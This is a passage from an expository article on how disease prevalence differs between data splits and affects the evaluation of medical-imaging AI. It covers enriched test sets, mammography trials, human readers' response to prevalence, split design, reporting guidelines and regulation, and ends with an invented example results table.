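On the test set, a prediction of no enhancement is wrong almost half the time. The researchers expect such a tool to be most useful in follow-up, where they consider a prevalence of 30% more realistic. At that prevalence, only about one such prediction in 20 would be wrong. Here the enriched test set makes the tool look less useful for follow-up than it would be, because that use depends on NPV instead of PPV.

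These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The network detected more than 90% of enhancing tumours of 2 cm³ or larger, but only about half of those around 0.01 cm³. If tumours found during follow-up tend to be smaller, the network's sensitivity will be lower in follow-up scans, which is an example of the spectrum effect. Performance also varied by the source of the scans. The published totals imply a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.70 on scans from the team's own hospital, which were closest to routine practice. At 30% prevalence, that sensitivity would mean about 37 missed tumours per 1,000 scans instead of 25.

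The specificity comes from only 117 scans, and its 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 0.825. This uncertainty has little effect on the NPV at 30% prevalence, but the PPV at 10% prevalence could be from about 0.23 to 0.37.

The study also compared the network with 11 radiologists, each of whom read 50 scans with an enhancing tumour and 50 without. The radiologists' precision was 0.680, against 0.968 for the network on the full test set, but much of that gap comes from the difference in prevalence. At 50% prevalence, the network's precision would be 0.781. The network still did better on balanced accuracy, which is a fairer comparison, scoring 0.830 against 0.698. Radiologists don't normally predict enhancement without contrast, so the result is only weak evidence about their ordinary work.

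### Mammography in reader studies and trials

In a reader study, radiologists interpret a fixed set of images under test conditions, often once with software and once without. *ESR Essentials: artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one where software raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Both conditions used the same design, so the improvement is good evidence that the software helped these radiologists in this setting.

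However, the absolute figures do not describe screening. At 0.6% prevalence, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77% would mean recalling 23% of women for further tests, with a PPV of 2%. In Sweden, radiologists using standard double reading recalled 2.0% of women, and about a quarter of those recalled had cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, reports that the first radiologist's original readings had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. Different national practices may explain part of the gap, but the cases in reader studies are probably harder to classify, and radiologists may recall women more readily when the decision does not affect a real patient.

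Enriched tests can also distort comparisons between software and radiologists. According to the European guide, software on its own had a pooled AUROC of 0.87 in reader studies, against 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared software with the original readings of consecutive screening patients, they performed about equally well. Prevalence alone cannot explain the different results, so either the cases or the radiologists' behaviour must have differed.

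The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations went to one radiologist if the software gave them a low or intermediate risk score, and to two if it gave them a high score. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions. The table combines results from several stages of the trial.

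| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate (first 80,033) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| PPV of a recall (first 80,033) | 28.3% | 24.8% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports a 29% increase in cancers found (95% interval 9% to 51%) and a 44% reduction in reading workload. The trial also shows why developers prefer enriched tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even after 80,033 women, the difference in detection between 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

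Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in January 2026, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Screening either missed these cancers or they grew afterwards. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The detection rates and sensitivities imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening.

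Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that patients do benefit, because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would be a stronger test. Higher sensitivity alone cannot show that patients benefit, since each additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity whether or not finding it helps the patient.

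Studies in other countries found similar detection rates but different PPVs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the PPV of a recall was 17.9% and 14.9% respectively. The German PPV was well below Sweden's because German radiologists recalled almost 4% of women. The German study was not randomised, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

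A retrospective study at natural prevalence, such as the Danish one, can measure the software's accuracy on typical patients but not how radiologists will respond to its advice. Only the trials and the other prospective studies measured how many women radiologists recalled and how many cancers they found when their decisions affected care. Of these, MASAI also compared workload and interval cancers between randomised groups.

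### How prevalence changes human readers

A program with a fixed threshold gives an image the same result however many diseased images come before it, but a person may not. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts breast screening, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, with standard laboratory search tasks, where half of the images contain a target. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time. This may be because they need stronger evidence before they report something unusual, and they may also stop searching sooner.

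Evans and colleagues tested this by secretly inserting 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each inserted case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, at a prevalence of 50%.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
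|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Seven of those 15 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, while the difference in false alarms was not.

The cancers were the same in both settings, so the spectrum effect cannot explain the result. But the settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. A study that changed only prevalence would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half their screening patients had cancer.

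An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect the radiologists' AUROC. This is compatible with the results from the clinic, because a stricter threshold changes the errors without changing how the images rank. When they reanalysed their data, they found changes in the radiologists' confidence ratings that fit this explanation.

The clinical results don't establish whether the radiologists' ability to distinguish cancers from healthy cases also fell. If their scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a stricter threshold alone would have reduced false alarms from 27% to about 10% for the same increase in misses. The observed rate was 20%, which suggests some loss of ability, but 50 healthy cases are too few to confirm it.

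The direction of the effect may depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other specialties, such as paediatricians and neurologists, became more likely to report one. Results from radiologists may therefore not apply to an emergency doctor who reads X-rays with the help of software.

Making disease seem more common can increase both detections and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added artificial targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the real targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and participants were no better at telling targets from harmless images.

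### Consequences for tests of AI-assisted reading

An enriched reader study can overestimate or underestimate the benefit of software. Suppose software leads radiologists to find half of the cancers they would otherwise miss. With the miss rates from Evans and colleagues, it would raise sensitivity by 6 percentage points in the laboratory and by 15 in the clinic, so an enriched study would underestimate the benefit.

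But radiologists may respond to the software differently in the two settings. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, nine in ten flags are correct at 50% prevalence, but only about one in 20 at 0.6%. Radiologists in the enriched study therefore have good reason to trust a flag, while those in the clinic may learn to dismiss flags, including those that mark real cancers. Resampling, which the RARE25 organisers used to restore a low prevalence, cannot correct for this because the radiologists made their decisions while reading the enriched set.

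Software can also change the prevalence that radiologists encounter. Mastrianni and colleagues studied programs that clear some patients without a human reading. They assumed that radiologists would keep the same threshold for the remaining patients, though they consider this unlikely. At one of their settings, the software has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.50, which would raise a prevalence of 0.6% to 1.0% among the remaining patients. This change is probably too small to matter much, since Evans and colleagues thought a rise from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their radiologists.

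Sorting patients by risk can have a larger effect. In the Swedish trial, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. If the other 10% contained, say, 80% of the cancers, cancer prevalence in that group would be eight times the average. Radiologists who knew this might expect more cancer and search those images more carefully, which could explain some of the trial's benefit. The trial measured the combined effect of the risk scores, the software's advice and the radiologists' response, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

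## Building and reporting splits

Some differences in prevalence between splits are avoidable, and others are harmless if the team records them. The best split depends on what an evaluator needs to measure. The table compares six designs. A team can also combine them, for example by reserving one hospital for testing and then enriching the sample from that hospital.

| Design | What it measures directly | Main limitation |
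|---|---|---|
| Random by patient | Performance on new patients from the same source, at its prevalence | Prevalence varies by chance, and other hospitals may differ |
| Stratified by class | The same, with nearly equal prevalence in every split | Simple for one label but difficult for many |
| Balanced | Sensitivity and specificity, with similar precision | PPV, accuracy and calibration apply only at 50% prevalence |
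| Enriched, with recorded sampling rates | Sensitivity and, after weighting, every score at the original prevalence | A few healthy cases may stand for thousands |
| Consecutive patients at natural prevalence | PPV, number of flags and calibration in that clinic | Few diseased cases unless the set is very large |
| Separate hospital or period | Performance with new patients, equipment and prevalence together | A change in score could come from any of these |

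Whatever the design, all of a patient's images belong in the same split. Otherwise the model can score well by recognising patients it has already seen.

Stratifying means dividing each class separately, so that every split gets a proportional share. A stratified tenth of the patients in ChestX-ray14 would always include 13 or 14 of the 134 with a hernia, while the number in a random tenth can vary widely. Stratifying by all 14 findings at once is harder, because they can occur in 16,384 combinations and the dataset has only 30,805 patients, so many combinations have too few patients to divide.

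Splitting patients by date imitates clinical use, because a hospital always applies a model to patients who come after those in the training data. It also shows whether prevalence is changing over time. Splitting by hospital is a harder test, since scanners, referrals and labelling may all differ.

### Why sampling rates make an enriched set recoverable

Suppose 20,000 women attend breast screening and 200 of them have cancer. A team builds a test set from all the women with cancer, all those who had a biopsy but no cancer, and a random sample of the rest. The Chicago mammography set described earlier had this design. The numbers here are invented:

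| Group | Women screened | In the test set | Sampling rate | Flagged in the test set | Flags they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 200 | 200 | All | 180 | 180 |
| No cancer, biopsy | 600 | 600 | All | 240 | 240 |
| No cancer, no biopsy | 19,200 | 400 | 1 in 48 | 12 | 576 |

In the test set, specificity is 75% and PPV is 42%. Dividing each count by its sampling rate recovers the screening specificity of 96% and PPV of 18%.

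The recorded rates correct both the balance between the classes and the mix of patients within the healthy class. A team that knew only that 1% of screened women have cancer would have to weight all the healthy women alike, so it would keep the specificity of 75% and predict a PPV of 3.5%, about a fifth of the true value.

Weighting works only if the team samples at random within each group and includes some patients from every group. If curators pick typical-looking cases by hand, a group's sampling rate no longer gives each patient's chance of being selected. If they leave out a group, such as patients with portable X-rays, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

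The weighted result can also be imprecise. The 12 flags in the last row count as 576 after weighting, and the 95% interval for that group's false-positive rate is 1.7% to 5.2%. From this uncertainty alone, the PPV could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. Adding women from the last group would narrow the range more than adding women with cancer.

### Choosing among 50 random splits

In their November 2026 study of chest X-ray classifiers, Chapagai and colleagues randomly split ChestX-ray14 50 times, holding out 20% of the patients for testing each time, and kept the most even split. They measured unevenness by adding up the absolute differences in prevalence between the training and test sets over all 14 findings, then halving the sum. This measure was 0.0094 for the split they kept and 0.0296 for the most uneven one.

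These values correspond to an average difference of 0.13 percentage points per finding in the chosen split and 0.42 in the worst of the 50 candidates. In the official split, pneumothorax alone differs by 7.4 points. Most of the improvement over the official split therefore came from splitting at random by patient, and choosing among the candidates added a little more.

Choosing a split by its label counts does not inflate the test score if the team chooses before training any model, but choosing a split by the model's score would.

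The procedure compared only the test set with everything else. The team later drew the validation set as a random 15% of the remaining patients, even though it used that set to choose its decision thresholds. The measure also gives little weight to rare findings. A finding that falls from 0.2% to 0.1% adds as much to the sum as one that rises from 18.0% to 18.1%, even though the first change halves the number of positive images. In log-odds, the differences are 0.69 and 0.007, so comparing log-odds would give rare findings more weight.

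### Whether matched splits hide a problem

A fair objection to matching prevalence across splits is that it can hide errors that appear at a different prevalence. If the training, validation and test sets all have a prevalence of 3%, probabilities and thresholds fitted on the validation set will look right on the test set, even if they would be wrong at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease.

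A mismatched split is a poor remedy, though. It tests only one other prevalence, usually one that nobody chose, and it often introduces other differences, as the official ChestX-ray14 list does. A team can learn more by keeping the splits matched and then changing the test set's prevalence through weighting or resampling. Godau and colleagues did this at 19 class ratios and changed nothing else, so they could attribute the resulting errors to prevalence.

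Resampling cannot replace a test at another hospital. Chapagai and colleagues applied their thresholds to CheXpert images from Stanford, where oedema was present in 17% of images, compared with 2.2% of their ChestX-ray14 test images. One network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, as it flagged only one of the 121 affected images, although its AUROC for oedema was still 0.83. Resampling the original test set to 17% oedema would not have revealed this failure, because sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.42. Either the oedema images or their labels must have differed between the two datasets. Radiologists labelled the CheXpert images, whereas the ChestX-ray14 labels came from written reports, and far more of the CheXpert images were taken from front to back.

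At Stanford, the same network's precision rose from 0.358 to 0.529, counting each combination of image and finding as one decision, while its sensitivity, calculated from the published counts, fell from about 0.46 to 0.30. Precision rose despite the lower sensitivity because findings were present in 14.7% of decisions at Stanford, compared with 5.9% in the original test set. Readers who saw only the precision would have concluded that the network worked better at Stanford. The comparison is rough because CheXpert has labels for only eight of the 12 findings.

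### What the reporting guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024) lists what to report when developing or testing a prediction model, and the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) explains each item. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) lists what to report in those studies, and *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives the wording of the items. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen et al., 2025) provides 34 questions for judging how well a team developed a model and whether its test results are biased.

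| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts per split | Participants and outcome events in every analysis, including tuning | Sample sizes for training, validation and testing | Whether the sample size was reasonable |
| Prevalence | Comparison of outcomes in the evaluation and development data | Whether the data match the intended patients | Whether the dataset is representative |
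| Case mix | Differences in setting and eligibility | Severity of disease, and other diagnoses in patients without it | Covered by the question on representativeness |
| Threshold | How the authors chose it | The reason for it, and whether they set it in advance | No separate question |
| Calibration | Part of the expected minimum | No item | An example of appropriate evaluation |
| Rebalanced data | Reason, method and any recalibration | No item | Whether the team recalibrated, and tested on data without the rebalancing |

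TRIPOD+AI is the most useful of the three for detecting a prevalence shift between splits. It tells authors to "specify the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis", with hyperparameter tuning as one of the examples. A reader can then calculate prevalence in both the validation and test sets. Its item on differences between development and evaluation data covers the setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors, but does not mention prevalence.

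In its item on rebalancing, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* warns that such methods yield "probability estimates that are too high", an error described earlier. Chapagai and colleagues gave positive images up to eight times the weight of negative ones during training, which multiplies the predicted odds of a finding by up to eight. Thresholds tuned on ordinary validation images compensate for this, but a doctor who saw the raw probabilities would still be misled.

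The guidelines disagree most about enriched test sets. Collins and colleagues say that evaluation data should reflect the patients for whom the model is intended. Moons and colleagues ask whether the dataset is representative and, where developers corrected for class imbalance, whether the evaluation was done "in a dataset without correction for imbalance". For an enriched set, the answer to the first question would probably be "no", though that does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. STARD-AI only requires authors to state whether their data "represent the distribution of the target condition" expected among the intended patients. If the sampling rates are recorded, weighting makes an enriched set representative again, which would largely satisfy both positions, but none of the three documents has an item for these rates.

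The reporting guidelines also differ on calibration. STARD-AI does not require a team to check its model's probabilities, which makes some sense for software that outputs only "flag" or "no flag" but not for software that displays a percentage. However, only STARD-AI asks for the severity of disease and the alternative diagnoses, which a reader needs to judge the spectrum effect.

None of the three limits how far prevalence may differ between splits or includes an item for reporting PPV at other prevalences. The *Metrics Reloaded* framework (2024) is a guide to choosing scores for image analysis, not to building splits. Researchers using it start with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task that includes class imbalance.

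*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), makes sensible additions to the checklists. It asks authors to report accuracy and net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds and across a range of credible prevalences, and to check calibration near the threshold as well as overall. It also calls calibration "a more robust and transportable property" than scores such as sensitivity, but under a pure prevalence shift, sensitivity transfers better than calibration.

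### Regulators

In its 2022 guidance on software that marks abnormalities, the FDA accepts that testing at natural prevalence can be impractical, which leaves more room for enrichment than the wording of TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a wider range of products. An FDA agenda puts finishing that draft on the "B-List", the lower of two priority levels, although Taylor reported that it was a top priority.

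The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people concerned. It sets no numerical limit on differences in prevalence between these datasets. It defines validation data to include data used for tuning, whereas the FDA, in its draft, asks manufacturers not to use "validation" in that sense. A company that applies in both markets should therefore state what it did with each split.

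### A completed results table

The table below reports results for an invented classifier that detects lung cancer on chest X-rays. It includes a row for where the threshold came from because this can matter more than the choice of network. In the Kermany study, Vangala and colleagues found that replacing the default threshold with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, while the best and worst of their eight pretrained networks differed by 0.060. Their paper ends with a seven-item reporting list.

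All intervals are 95% intervals. The PPVs at 1% and 5% prevalence are valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the threshold remains 0.044 on the validation set's scale.

| Item | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Training set | Hospital A, 2015–2019: 40,000 patients, 1,200 with cancer (3.0%); training batches balanced to 50% |
| Validation set | Hospital A, 2015–2019, other patients: 8,000 patients, 240 with cancer (3.0%) |
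| Test set | Hospital B, 2021–2022: 1,500 patients, 300 with cancer (20%) |
| Sampling of the test set | All 300 patients with cancer and a random 1,200 of the 14,700 without it (8.2%); prevalence before sampling 2.0% |
| Images and labels | One image per patient; biopsy or two years of follow-up in all three sets |
| Case mix, patients with cancer | 180 early tumours (150 flagged) and 120 advanced tumours (114 flagged) |
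| Case mix, patients without cancer | 390 with another lung disease (48 flagged) and 810 without one (24 flagged) |
| Origin of the calibration | Temperature and constant fitted on the validation set; logits then lowered by 0.42 to match Hospital B's prevalence of 2.0% |
| Origin of the threshold | Chosen on the validation set for 90% sensitivity, before testing: 0.044, equivalent to 0.029 after the prevalence correction |
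| AUROC | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) |
| Sensitivity | 264 of 300: 0.88 (0.84–0.91) |
| Specificity | 1,128 of 1,200: 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Calibration at Hospital B, weighted by sampling rate | Average predicted probability 2.1%, observed prevalence 2.0%; calibration plot supplied separately |
| PPV at 1% prevalence | 0.13 (0.11–0.16) |
| PPV at 2% prevalence (Hospital B) | 0.23 (0.19–0.27) |
| PPV at 5% prevalence | 0.44 (0.38–0.49) |
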